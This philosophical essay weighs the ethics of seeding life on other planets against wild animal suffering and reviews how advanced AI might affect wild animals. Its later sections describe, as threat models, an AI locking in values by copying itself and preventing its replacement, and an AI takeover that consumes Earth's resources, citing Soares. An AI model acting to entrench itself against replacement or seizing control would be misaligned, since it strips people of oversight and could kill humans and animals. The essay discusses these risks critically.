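1. Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life elsewhere in the galaxy could last much longer. Some red dwarf stars shine for trillions of years.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
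3. Life may be rare in the galaxy.
4. Existential risks threaten humanity, and no other species on Earth can send life elsewhere.

From these he concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life, meaning a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it. The reasoning is longtermist, in that the future could be so long that an act that shapes it could matter more than almost anything people do for the present. If spreading life would lead to billions of years of it, even a modest chance that life exists only on Earth could justify the expense.

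To support the second premise, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person on Earth knows that every other living thing will die painlessly soon after she does. She could save some fragments of life with a fair amount of effort, but chooses not to. Sivula expects most people to think she did something wrong, even though no human is left to be harmed. They may think so, but the example includes no suffering and no description of what the rescued life would be like. If she knew that most of the creatures descended from it would starve within days, her decision would seem much more defensible.

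He also offers an argument for people who are unsure how much additional life is worth. They might think that more life is always better, that each addition is worth less than the one before, or that additions make no difference. Seeding is better on the first two views and only wastes some money on the third, so an uncertain person should favour it. The argument works only because all three views rule out the possibility that additional life could make things worse. If that is possible, seeding risks more than money, and the potential loss may be as large as the potential gain.

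Sivula raises the missing possibility himself later in the same paper, when he considers wild animal suffering. He thinks engineers might solve the problem of harming alien life, for example by choosing targets where life could not have begun. Suffering is a harder problem because it counts against seeding even a planet that is certainly sterile. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) suggests that a mission might satisfy most ethical systems if it avoided planets that may already have life. This suggestion overlooks ethical systems that count the feelings of creatures that would later evolve on the seeded planets.

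The case for seeding life also depends on which living things matter. Anthropocentrism, the view that only humans have intrinsic value, provides little support for seeding, since people will probably never benefit. Sivula distinguishes strong biocentrism, on which every living thing has intrinsic value, from weak biocentrism, on which only complex or sentient life does. If bacteria are common in the galaxy but animals are rare, a weak biocentrist has good reason to send complex cells. If the galaxy is already full of complex life, there is little reason to add more, unless life related to us has special importance.

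Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, finds compelling reasons to safeguard Earth's life by seeding other worlds, but recommends caution because the result could be extremely good or extremely bad. He gives less weight to objections that seeding would be unnatural or would spoil lifeless places. It is hard to see how the integrity of a barren planet could matter as much as the lives of a quadrillion fish, whether those lives are good or bad, though someone who thinks people should leave Jupiter alone for its own sake would disagree.

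### What creators owe their creatures

Gary David O'Brien thinks the expected value of a seeding mission is negative. But *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World‐Creation* also contains an argument that does not depend on adding up good and bad. It is based on procreative ethics, the part of philosophy about when it is acceptable to have children. People who create sentient beings have duties to them, including, according to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a duty to give them "a reasonable chance of flourishing". The senders of a panspermia mission cannot do this, because they cannot choose what evolves and will be long dead when it does. If evolution goes as it has on Earth, most of the animals will die young.

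The argument can imply that it is wrong to create a world even when that world passes a utilitarian test. In the brood of 1,000 fish, total enjoyment exceeded total suffering when only one in ten of the young that died could feel. Yet each of the 102 or so fish that could feel had only about a 2 per cent chance of growing up, and few people would call that chance reasonable.

One reply is that panspermists don't create animals the way a parent creates a particular child, because they only launch bacteria whose remote descendants might one day be sentient. Distance probably weakens responsibility for outcomes that nobody could foresee, but it's a poor excuse for Mautner or Gros, since both choose their cargo in the hope that complex creatures will result.

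A more serious difficulty is the non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young fish on a seeded planet would never have existed without the mission, so the senders could not have given it a better start. If its short life was good for it on balance, it is hard to see how they wronged it. O'Brien needs to hold that people can wrong someone by creating them in bad enough conditions, even if their life is slightly better than none. Many people accept this about human parents, believing that they should not deliberately conceive a child they will be unable to look after. Those who reject it can still object to the mission on behalf of the animals whose lives would be bad on balance, but the dispute then returns to how many of those there would be.

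The duty also has to be compatible with human history. Until a few centuries ago, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and hardly anyone thinks their parents all did wrong by having them. So a reasonable chance of flourishing can't require very good odds of growing up. But those parents could feed, protect and comfort their children, and most had little choice about how dangerous the world was. A fish on a seeded planet would have far worse odds and nobody to help it, and the people who seeded the planet could easily have chosen not to. The exact threshold therefore matters much less for fish than for human families in hard times.

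### Does this condemn the wildlife on Earth?

People who hear the case against creating new wildlife often reply that if nature is so terrible that nobody should copy it, then we should kill every wild animal on Earth. Since that is plainly wrong, they argue, the case must contain a mistake. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the "logger argument", after the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase for the idea of destroying habitats for the animals' own good. The manuscript finds no one who has made exactly this argument in print, but reports that it comes up constantly in conversation.

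Its main reply is that creating and killing are different acts. Someone can think it wrong to conceive a child intending to abandon it without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Animals that already exist generally seem to want to avoid death, and many people believe this gives them a claim against being killed. Animals that don't exist have no such claim to be created. John and Sebo add that exterminating animals would probably have bad effects on people's values and habits, which is a reason against it even for someone who looks only at consequences.

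This answer is enough for most moral views, but it is harder to accept for a classical utilitarian who is convinced that suffering predominates in nature. On that view, killing matters only through its effects, so it would be right to end all wild animal life if people could do so painlessly, without any loss to themselves, and had no better way to help. A utilitarian can reply that these conditions never hold, that the estimates are too uncertain to act on, and that people may learn to improve wild animals' lives instead. Those are good practical reasons, but the principle still implies that ending wild animal life would be right if the conditions did hold. The logger argument therefore has some force against the claim that total suffering alone determines what is right, but almost none against O'Brien's argument from duties.

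The reasons for opposing wildlife on Mars also count against introducing animals to parts of Earth that have very few, such as deserts, polar regions and the dead zones of the oceans. The manuscript accepts this implication, but leaves open whether restoring a forest that people recently cut down is different.

### Is more pleasure than pain enough?

If wild animals enjoy more than they suffer, a classical utilitarian has a reason to create more of them. According to the manuscript, a 2023 article by Sebo implies something close to this, since it suggests that utilitarians should consider terraforming to produce as many happy nonhumans as possible. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes on animal minds, has made a similar case for restoring wild habitats on Earth.

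The manuscript treats a surplus of pleasure as too low a bar and compares creating such a world to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in constant misery. Many readers feel that the citizens' happiness does not make this acceptable. The proportions are much worse in the brood with 102 feeling fish, where there are fifty victims for every beneficiary. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the citizens of Omelas choose to keep the child there, while the fish have no such choice. But the people who decide whether to create the ocean are in much the same position as the citizens.

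Utilitarians can answer that stricter standards also have awkward results. Every generation of humans includes some people who live in agony, and they did not consent to being born either. If no amount of happiness for others can justify that, having children is always wrong. The philosopher David Benatar accepts roughly this conclusion, on somewhat different grounds, but very few people agree with him. A critic of new biospheres therefore needs a standard that most human families meet and most wild populations fail. O'Brien's standard, a reasonable chance of flourishing, fits fairly well because it is based on each creature's prospects and allows for some suffering.

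Some would say that the stricter standard protects only humans, who can make plans for their lives and resent the conditions of their birth. But the manuscript argues that a tadpole can be hurt just as a child can, so a separate rule for animals looks like prejudice. This is persuasive about pain but less so about consent, which no animal could ever give. The objection based on pain is strong enough without an appeal to consent.

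### Can the value of life outweigh suffering?

Defenders of biotic ethics could admit that a new biosphere would be miserable and still want to create it. Sivula sketches this position without endorsing it. On this view, a galaxy might be better as a whole because it contains life, even if suffering exceeds happiness. He thinks this will convince only people who place a very high value on life's existence. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has tried to show that many of us do. He thinks most people would create a living world rather than a lifeless one, and would destroy the lifeless one if they had to destroy one of the two. It isn't clear what this shows, because people probably picture forests and birdsong when they answer. A better test would tell them that most of the animals in the living world are larvae dying of hunger.

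According to the manuscript, it is presumptuous to decide that someone else should exist for a reason that has nothing to do with how their life will feel. But parents have children for many reasons, including to carry on a family name, and nobody minds much if the children have good lives. Creating someone for such a reason seems wrong only when you expect their life to be bad. The objection therefore applies only to net-negative lives, but this defence of biotic ethics is meant to justify creating exactly those lives.

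Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, wants longtermists to take environmental values seriously, but he is wary of risking vast suffering to create new ecosystems. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering is bad, while only some people think that organisms or ecosystems are good in themselves, so it could be reckless to risk a vast amount of something known to be bad for something only plausibly good. An ecocentrist who felt as sure about ecosystems as about pain would reject the premise that the value of ecosystems is less certain. For everyone less sure, the argument is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to spread wild animals to other worlds.

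Much of this conflict would disappear if people created living worlds without animals. Animals make up so little of Earth's living matter that leaving them out would barely reduce the total, even for somebody who wanted to maximise living mass. Panspermists could partly achieve this by sending only bacteria. The compromise would do little to satisfy people who value sentience or intelligence, and it would mean giving up Mautner's hope for new species that spread life further.

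### Waiting for better answers

Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg start from the fact that people, including the two of them, disagree about this question. Their paper contrasts biocentrism, which favours seeding, with welfarism, the view that only the wellbeing of sentient creatures matters. Sandberg explains that he leans towards one and Soryl towards the other, and that most moral views lie somewhere between. Biocentrists consider additional life good by definition, while welfarists think creating a sentient being is good only if it goes on to live a good life, so welfarists can't assume in advance that a new biosphere would be an improvement.

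Soryl and Sandberg ask what people should do while they don't know which view is right. They point to uncertainty about facts, such as what would evolve, and about values. They also note that a mission might be impossible to undo and that countries have no agreed way of controlling space technology. They propose a temporary moratorium until someone can predict the long-term results well enough for the decision to be ethically robust. According to Centauri Dreams, the moratorium would cover both developing and using panspermia technology. It would end once people widely agreed on a clear strategy that did not risk astronomical suffering.

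Two authors with opposed leanings could both sign this proposal, which is a point in its favour. Still, its terms suit the welfarist better. The moratorium would last until somebody can predict what will evolve on another planet over a billion years. That may never be possible, so the moratorium might in practice be permanent. A biocentrist would do better to ask for research with a review date, and perhaps for permission to develop capsules without launching them.

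The reviewer at Centauri Dreams is unconvinced for a different reason, arguing that all life involves suffering and people choose to live anyway, so there is no reason to hold back from creating life that might one day be intelligent. But nearly all the people who make that choice have survived childhood and know roughly what their lives are like, whereas a larva that starves on its second day never chose to live. Even a hard struggle to stay alive is little evidence that an animal's life is good, because natural selection favours the struggle whether the life is good or bad.

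Waiting is attractive because people who hold off can still seed planets later, but if they seed them and regret it, they may be unable to undo it. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this an asymmetry in option value, and adds that the designers of a mission would make the organisms as hard to kill as they could. Seeding might still be reversible. Mautner's capsules would take 200,000 years to travel 100 light years, and animals might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve after that, so a civilisation that survived would have plenty of time to send something faster and sterilise the planet. But it would first have to find all the microbes, and Mautner expects most of those aimed at star-forming clouds to miss or pass through, or to end up in comets that drift into the rest of the galaxy.

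Waiting is also risky, since humanity might not be around later to launch anything. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Suppose a good result is worth 100 and a bad one −100, and someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that seeding would be good. The expected value of launching now is 60 − 40 = 20. Suppose instead that they wait a century, and that any catastrophe would end the chance to launch.

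- If research settles the question in that time, they launch only if seeding is good, which is worth ⅚ × 60 = 50.
- If research settles nothing, they launch anyway, which is worth ⅚ × 20, or about 17.

Waiting is better as long as research has more than a 10 per cent chance of settling the question. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that seeding was good would do better to launch now, because launching would be worth 80 to them and waiting at most 75. The risk of extinction therefore justifies haste only for people who are already very confident, and the evidence about wild animals doesn't support that much confidence in either direction.

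Delay also puts about three galaxies a year out of reach as the universe expands, but roughly 20 billion are still reachable in principle. Waiting a thousand years would lose about one in seven million of them, and slow capsules could never reach any of these galaxies.

### When anyone can launch

A moratorium has to bind everyone who could break it. Sandberg expects that small countries and rich individuals, as well as the major space powers, will soon be able to afford a mission. The cargo could be tiny. Mautner calculated that about a gram of microbes, divided among millions of capsules and aimed at the nearby star Fomalhaut, would deliver around a hundred capsules to a suitable planet. Each capsule would hold a million freeze-dried organisms. He makes optimistic assumptions about aim and survival, but even a million times as many microbes would weigh only about a tonne.

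When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that seeding a certain planet would be bad, with a value of −1, and that several groups each estimate its value. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a group launches if its own estimate is above zero. A single group would launch by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With five independent groups, the chance that at least one launches is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent, even if none of them is reckless or badly informed.

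The groups would do better by deciding together. If the five launched only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 3 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would make such a mistake almost impossible, but it would block a good mission, with a value of +1, 58 per cent of the time. A majority rule would let that mission go ahead 97 per cent of the time. Soryl and Sandberg ask for widespread agreement, which seems about right if it means a large majority rather than unanimity.

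This calculation assumes that the groups are making errors about the same quantity. But a committed biocentrist and a committed welfarist may agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions, and there may be no error that pooling their estimates could correct. The case for acting together then rests on fairness, because a person with unusual values could commit a planet to a billion years of animal life that most people would have voted against. Existing space law offers only limited protection against this, since its contamination rules were not written for deliberate seeding.

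The table shows how the main moral views apply to a planet that is certainly lifeless, assuming that complex cells sent there would probably eventually lead to sentient animals.

| Moral view | What matters | Seed the planet now? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panbiotic ethics | The amount of life and how long it lasts | Yes, with complex cells | Very little |
| Weak biocentrism | Complex or sentient life | Yes, if such life is rare | Finding that complex life is common; counting suffering heavily |
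| Ecocentrism | Whole ecosystems, and the organisms in them | Uncertain; Owe prefers to bring complete ecosystems | A way to build them with little suffering |
| Respect for lifeless places | Planets as they are | No | Deciding that living worlds are worth more |
| Anthropocentrism | Human wellbeing | No strong reason to | People coming to care about the project, or planning to live there |
| Classical utilitarianism | Total happiness minus suffering | Wait, unless confident that happiness would be greater | Better evidence about wild animals' lives |
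| Suffering-focused ethics | Above all, preventing suffering | No | Near certainty that nothing sentient would evolve |
| Creators' duties | Each creature's chance of flourishing | No | A reliable way to look after the animals, or to prevent them from evolving |
| Caution under moral uncertainty | Avoiding a terrible mistake on any plausible view | Not yet | Research that narrows the disagreement, and broad consent |

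## Would people with advanced AI reduce suffering in nature instead?

People who survived the arrival of advanced AI might reduce suffering in nature as well as spread nature. They could do this deliberately by treating diseases, limiting births or changing the animals, but they would need to care about wild animals and know what they were doing. They could also do it unintentionally, because cities, mines and factories leave less room for wildlife, though this is an improvement only if the lives it prevents would have been bad.

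### Helping on purpose

People already help some wild animals for their own benefit. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine and cleared the disease from foxes in most of western Europe. To protect cattle, the United States and its neighbours drove out the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living mammals, by releasing sterile males from Florida to Panama. Wild deer benefited too. The fly has spread north again through Central America and Mexico since 2023, so maintaining such gains takes continued effort.

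Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* sorts larger proposals into fertility control, extra food or water in hard seasons, and protection from disease and parasites. Contraceptives could come in darts or edible pellets. Extra food alone would let more young survive to breed, and the larger population would soon be hungry again, so anyone who fed wild animals would also have to limit births.

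Reducing births would make the most difference in species that have many offspring. If the pair of fish in the earlier example had 100 young instead of 1,000 and two still survived, the brood's total welfare would rise from −2,700 to about +1,050. The number of adult fish would stay the same.

That result assumes that each remaining fry is ten times as likely to survive. This could happen if food limited their survival, but if predators ate most of them anyway, the fish might die out. With fewer fry, more copepods would also go uneaten, and copepods outnumber fish at least a thousandfold.

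Nobody can give contraceptives to a million billion fish, so some writers hope to use gene drives instead. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all of a parent's young inherit it, rather than the usual half. If animals mate at random and the copying never fails, the share of chromosomes without the drive is squared each generation, so 0.99 becomes 0.98, then 0.96. A drive that starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes is on more than 99 per cent after nine generations. That might take a year for some insects, but 180 years for an animal that breeds at 20.

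The philosopher Kyle Johannsen proposed in 2017 that gene drives could reduce the number of young in species that have many offspring. According to *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (Delon and Purves, 2018), David Pearce also suggests changing predators, either by removing their urge to hunt and feeding them cultured meat or by altering them so that they can live on plants. If lions stopped eating zebras, the zebras would multiply until they ran short of grass, so this plan would also need fertility control.

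Pearce also wants to spread gene variants that make pain milder. Natural selection would normally remove a variant that left animals worse at avoiding injury, but a gene drive can spread even if it reduces the number of its carriers' surviving young by almost half, because each carrier passes it to twice the usual share of its young. This advantage may not last, because animals with a mutation that blocked the drive and preserved normal pain would leave more descendants, which would gradually take over. Delon and Purves add that gene drives don't work in species that reproduce without sex.

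These methods could relieve at most one planet's worth of suffering unless people also helped animals on other planets. Milan Ćirković relied on the possibility of helping them when he told Émile Torres that staying on Earth would abandon them.

His argument holds only if such worlds exist. If one in a million of the galaxy's roughly 300 million habitable planets has suffering animals, there are about 300 planets to help. Relieving the suffering on all of them would roughly offset creating 300 similar biospheres elsewhere. But if complex cells rarely evolve, neither native nor seeded microbes will often lead to animals. Anyone who considers panspermia harmless because evolution would stop at bacteria should therefore expect few animals in need of rescue. Terraforming could still create many suffering animals, because settlers would bring animals with them.

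### Can anyone predict the effects?

Delon and Purves accept that people should relieve suffering in nature if they can do so without making matters worse. They deny that anyone could know, now or in the foreseeable future, that a large intervention would meet this condition. An ecosystem can settle into several states, and a disturbance can push it from one to another. The state it ends up in depends partly on its history, so the same treatment might have different effects on two lakes that look alike.

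Ecosystems with fewer species and shorter food chains also tend to be less resilient and less predictable. Removing predators or suppressing fast-breeding animals could therefore make it harder to predict what happens next. Delon and Purves also think that doing harm may be worse than allowing it, in which case a failed intervention would be worse than not intervening.

The screwworm illustrates the difficulty. After it disappeared from Texas, deer there multiplied and ate plants that other animals lived in or fed on. Getting rid of screwworm maggots was plainly good for deer that would have had them, but nobody has worked out whether it was good for wild animals as a whole.

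Mal Graham (2025) replies in *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable* that this kind of uncertainty affects nearly everything people do. For example, flying into windows may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. Glass with visible patterns could give each bird it saved another year or two. The bird would then die in some other way, most likely caught by a predator, after eating many more insects. It is hard to say whether the result would be better overall.

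Health charities and AI laws also affect enormous numbers of insects by changing how people use land. Their supporters usually consider only the effects on humans, an approach Graham calls "spotlighting". If that is acceptable, people can likewise judge bird-safe glass by what it does for birds. Otherwise, uncertain effects on insects are as much a problem for the charities and laws as for the glass. Graham considers other ways to handle this uncertainty, such as ignoring effects that nobody can estimate or choosing projects that barely disturb ecosystems, and finds that none of them makes helping wild animals uniquely hopeless. For example, stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter could reduce their pain without changing how many fish there are.

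This is a good answer to anyone who funds malaria nets without considering insects but rejects bird-safe glass because of its effects on insects. It doesn't show that people can redesign an ecosystem. Delon and Purves excluded small, local projects from their claim from the start, so Graham's most convincing examples don't count against it. A sceptic could also accept the comparison and conclude that nobody knows whether any project does good overall.

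Other philosophers also reject the word "intractable", including Catia Faria in *Tractability* (2023), a chapter of a book on wild animals. Tristan Katz, in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), argues that people may intervene before they understand everything if the benefit to animals is large and the ecological risk is small. That rule seems sensible, and it would allow many vaccination campaigns but probably not a gene drive in the near future, since gene drives are meant to spread and would be hard to recall.

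Delon and Purves call for models that reliably predict how an intervention would affect species, ecosystems and animals' wellbeing. AI might help to build them. In the 2025 report for Wild Animal Initiative, Graham suggests that problems expected to need 50 to 100 years of research might be solved in just a few, but that progress will be uneven, with monitoring and modelling likely to speed up early. AI tools can already find a particular behaviour in long video recordings much faster than a person can. Graham imagines satellites that track the health of ever smaller animals, and microphones sensitive enough to pick up one animal's breathing. Computers could then search the recordings for patterns, such as whether welfare changes with age.

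Fieldwork would be slower, because people would have to catch animals, take blood and test whether a supposed sign of distress indicates distress. Graham expected this to remain a bottleneck until robots became much more capable. For a while, AI might be very good at building models but have only poor data for them. Graham therefore suggests scientists concentrate on physiological experiments and leave some of the modelling to future AI.

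The delay matters because a model can predict every birth and death correctly and still be wrong about welfare, and more computing power will not reveal how long a fish suffers. In the fish example, the number of fish stayed the same, but whether the total was good or bad depended on how long each early death lasted.

Better science could also make people more willing to take animals into space. People who thought, even mistakenly, that they had learned how to give animals good lives there would no longer share Graham's reason for holding back.

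### Fewer animals as a side effect

So far, people have affected wild animals mostly by accident. A participant in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Symposium* argued that people's moral intentions have had no effect on animals' total welfare, which has changed mainly because of land use. Farms are an exception, since they treat animals badly on purpose to save money, but the claim is plausible for wildlife.

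In his 2025 review *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, tries to work out whether people reduce suffering in this way. He uses the number of arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) as a rough measure because they make up nearly all animals, and he assumes that most of them have bad lives. Some studies report that insect populations have fallen by more than 75 per cent, but his calculations use a cautious 10 per cent.

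He doubts whether the decline will last. Species that survive a mass extinction tend to be small and to breed fast, so the eventual recovery might produce more short-lived animals than before. Warmer places also have more insects. But Adelstein notes that most of the effect of today's emissions should fade within 100,000 years, while ecosystems can take millions of years to recover from a mass extinction.

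His evidence for such slow recovery comes from fossils. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years, and the number of species took about 10 million years to return to its earlier level. Adelstein also reports a 15-million-year gap in the insect fossil record after the end-Permian extinction, though he accepts that some insects must have been alive during it. He compared the trend in diversity before each of the five great mass extinctions with what followed, and judged that four reduced diversity in the long run. Diversity nearly doubled after the remaining one, at the end of the Triassic.

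Most of this evidence is about the number of species, but the amount of suffering depends on the number of animals. The plankton study shows that a sea with few species can be full of life, since the ocean was again moving carbon efficiently into deep water while species numbers were still low. Adelstein's comparison of habitats today is no firmer, because he asked ChatGPT to rank them by number of arthropods and was unsure how far to trust the answer.

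Adelstein is about 65 per cent confident that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run. That modest confidence fits the evidence, but the estimate would matter little to someone who thinks that insects feel nothing, or that their lives are as likely to be good as bad.

Settling space could easily cancel the gain. Adelstein supposes that people alive today will keep insect numbers 1 per cent lower for a million years. With 10¹⁸ insects alive at once, that would prevent 10²² insect-years. One new planet with as many insects as Earth would add the same number in 10,000 years. Adelstein allows for this, claiming only that continued human existence will benefit wild animals if people don't spread wild animal suffering into space. He finds it extremely unclear whether the far future will be good or bad overall, but leans towards good.

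AI might also return land to nature. Farming takes up nearly half the world's habitable land, most of it for livestock. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) expect some new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen. If pastures then became forest, there could be more wild animals than there are now, so it isn't safe to assume that the decline in wildlife will continue. But an economy growing quickly because of AI might instead cover the land with mines and solar panels.

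### Would people want to help?

Whether people use AI to help animals depends on what they want from nature. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at Wild Animal Initiative, reviewed the evidence in March 2026. Surveys from 2020 and 2023 suggest that people have some moral concern for wild animals, but less for those they see as pests, such as rats, or find hard to relate to, such as flies. The animals people care about least are also by far the most numerous. Sleegers and colleagues found in 2025 that people support some narrow ways of helping wildlife, but Eckerström Liedholm doubts that this support would extend to changing nature on a large scale for the animals' own sake.

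Sandler and Palmer (2025) write in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservation has historically been concerned with species and ecosystems instead of individual animals. A conservationist may be pleased with a healthy cod population even though nearly every larva dies. Graham notes that conservationists and people who use nature, for example by hunting, have much more power than animal rights advocates, many of whom also prefer to leave wildlife alone.

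These groups can mostly avoid arguing today because few large interventions are possible. If AI suddenly made many of them possible, the conflict would become urgent. Graham believes people could already use gene drives to improve wild animals' lives considerably, but finds it hard to say so in public without seeming naive about technology. Some scientists already reject AI tools altogether, and Graham worries that similar attitudes could keep people from using AI to help wild animals.

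AI developers' principles also matter if people come to rely on AI for advice about nature. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review led by Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse, in which only two of about 70 guidelines and policy documents on AI ethics explicitly mentioned animal welfare. The reviewers also checked the materials for about 70 university courses on AI or computer ethics. None discussed how AI affects animals, although one dealt with wildlife preservation. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave. That is progress, but a general concern for animals doesn't settle whether to interfere with predators or put a forest on Mars.

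Tests of AI models have had mixed results. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that several kinds of AI system had absorbed people's biases against certain animals, and a 2024 test by Ghose and colleagues found similar tendencies. In 2025, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues reported that language models usually recognised when a statement discriminated against animals but seldom condemned it. The models expressed slightly less of this prejudice than people did on questionnaires, but when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals.

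Another 2025 test, AnimalHarmBench, uses more than 4,000 questions to measure whether a model's answers could increase or reduce harm to animals. Leading models' results differed significantly. Such tests mainly measure how models respond when people might mistreat animals. A model could do well on them and still advise leaving a starving seal pup alone because starvation is natural.

Lizka and West doubt that improving current models will help much in the distant future. Developers may train later systems quite differently, or drop these improvements to please customers. Competition may also matter more than anybody's values. A farmer who cares about animals can struggle to compete with cheaper, crueller farms, and AI systems that gave up resources to help wildlife might lose to rivals in the same way.

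### Lock-in and moral change

Present attitudes could matter so much mainly because of value lock-in, in which the values of one period become fixed for a very long time. This might happen if a government gave a very capable AI rules to enforce that nobody could change later. In the past, rulers died and each generation questioned what the last one believed. An AI could keep enforcing the same rules through exact copies of itself and prevent anyone from replacing it.

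Animal suffering could continue without anyone intending it. Lizka and West point out that American law already requires the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If an AI carried out such a law indefinitely, farms might keep running after people had stopped eating meat. A well-meant agreement to continue historical practices could similarly prolong the suffering of wild animals. If an AI permanently enforced a promise to keep nature as it is, it would also preserve nature's parasites and famines.

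Locking in values too early could make people less likely ever to help wild animals. Suppose that in each century people have a 10 per cent chance of beginning to take suffering in nature seriously and never stopping. If values remain free to change, the chance that this has happened after ten centuries is 65 per cent. If values become fixed after one century, it stays at 10 per cent. In reality, concern for animals could also fade, so a society that already cared might have good reason to want lock-in.

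Eckerström Liedholm thinks concern for wild animals might grow if people had more wealth and free time. But rich countries have stronger animal protection laws and also more factory farming than they had a century ago, so wealth can increase both sympathy for animals and harm to them.

Developers could try to avoid the problem by building concern for every sentient creature into an AI from the start. Eckerström Liedholm thinks this could be dangerous, citing a warning by Dearnaley about a "tyranny of the tiny". There are at least 100 million copepods for every human, so an AI that added up every creature's interests might treat human extinction as a minor loss if it made copepods happier. He favours AI that takes some account of animals without making their total welfare its overriding goal.

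### The March 2026 debate

In the EA Forum's debate week, from 23 to 29 March 2026, people voted on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. The organiser, Toby Tremlett, had first planned to ask about "other sentient beings" (Tremlett 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*), but chose "animals" to signal that the debate was not mainly about digital minds.

Anyone with an account could mark their position on a scale from disagreement to agreement and explain it in a comment. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, deliberately let voters decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority disagreeing in the final vote, with one cluster who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and very few who mostly agreed.

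The vote is a poor guide to what will happen. The voters chose to take part, and the site's users are unusually interested in both AI and animals. Voters also used the scale in different ways. Michael Dickens thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that animals would do well. An earlier version of the statement had used that figure to define "probably", so he wondered whether he should vote exactly in the middle. Jim Buhler put his marker at zero because he thinks nobody has good grounds for an opinion either way.

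The 18 posts written for the week are more useful, because some give reasons for a specific number. In one of them, included in Tremlett's selection *Best of*, Eckerström Liedholm estimates a 30 per cent chance that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. He started at 50 per cent, to represent knowing nothing, and then lowered the figure. He thinks that if AGI goes well for humans, it will most likely have adopted roughly the values of an average person today, who accepts factory farms. If AGI arrives within 5 to 25 years, as he expects, people will have little time to improve those values.

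The number also depends on his definitions. Under them, things go well for humans if they are at least as well off as now. For animals, the ratio of good experiences to bad ones must be meaningfully higher than today and above one, which is a much stricter test. The animal test also ignores how many animals there are. Suppose wild animals on Earth now have 80 units of enjoyment and 100 of suffering. If people halved both, the ratio would stay the same and the outcome would fail his test, despite halving the suffering. If they instead filled a thousand planets with 110 units of enjoyment and 100 of suffering each, the outcome would pass with a thousand times as much suffering. A suffering-focused reader would consider the first outcome good and the second bad.

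Katz put the chance of a good result at 20 per cent. He thought AGI might help people make better decisions, which would be good for wild animals, but that it was more likely to make decisions for people. If it did, he thought it about equally likely to reason its way to more concern for animals or to lock in present values. These estimates suggest at least a 50 per cent chance of a good result, unless he expects the hopeful possibilities to fail quite often. He said he would refuse to gamble everything on such odds anyway.

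More hopeful participants expected technology to make it easier to treat animals well. Erich Grunewald argued that people's values towards animals have improved over time, but that cheap factory farming has so far outweighed the improvement. He compared this with the industrial revolution, which may have made many people worse off before better values prevailed. He expects that caring about animals will eventually require almost no sacrifice, because meat substitutes can still get much cheaper and tastier, while meat has little room left to improve. He also hopes that a superintelligence could give people good advice on helping wild animals, which they hardly know how to do today.

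Aidan Kankyoku put the chance that things would go well for animals at 70 per cent, but still wanted people to work on making AI good for them. Another participant, Camille, hoped for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and found it hard to imagine that such reflection would leave animals out. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI like that, and some people might still love wild nature as it is, even after long reflection.

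Grunewald's argument about cost is stronger for farms than for wild animals. A cheaper alternative can end animal farming without changing anyone's values, because people keep farmed animals mainly for what they produce. But people keep wild nature largely because they love it, so Lizka and West expect wild animals to be the most likely victims of any animal suffering that remains after AI has transformed the economy. Greater wealth would make it cheaper to vaccinate the animals in a forest, but also to plant forests on other planets.

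Max Reith, another participant, thought AGI's expected effect on wild animals would be bad even if it were as likely to help existing animals as to spread new ones, because new biospheres could multiply the suffering many times.

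## What would happen to wild animals if AI replaced humanity?

People can help wild animals, or take them to other planets, only if they stay in charge. An AI that took over might use up the Earth, ignore the animals on it, break down and leave them alive, or create more animals for its own purposes. If it destroyed Earth's animals, they would lose something only if their lives would otherwise have been good. If it left them alone, the takeover's effect on them would depend on how people would have treated them.

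### If AI uses up the Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, expect an AI takeover to kill animals along with people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI with no ill will would destroy living things while gathering energy. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It might also burn plants and animals as fuel.

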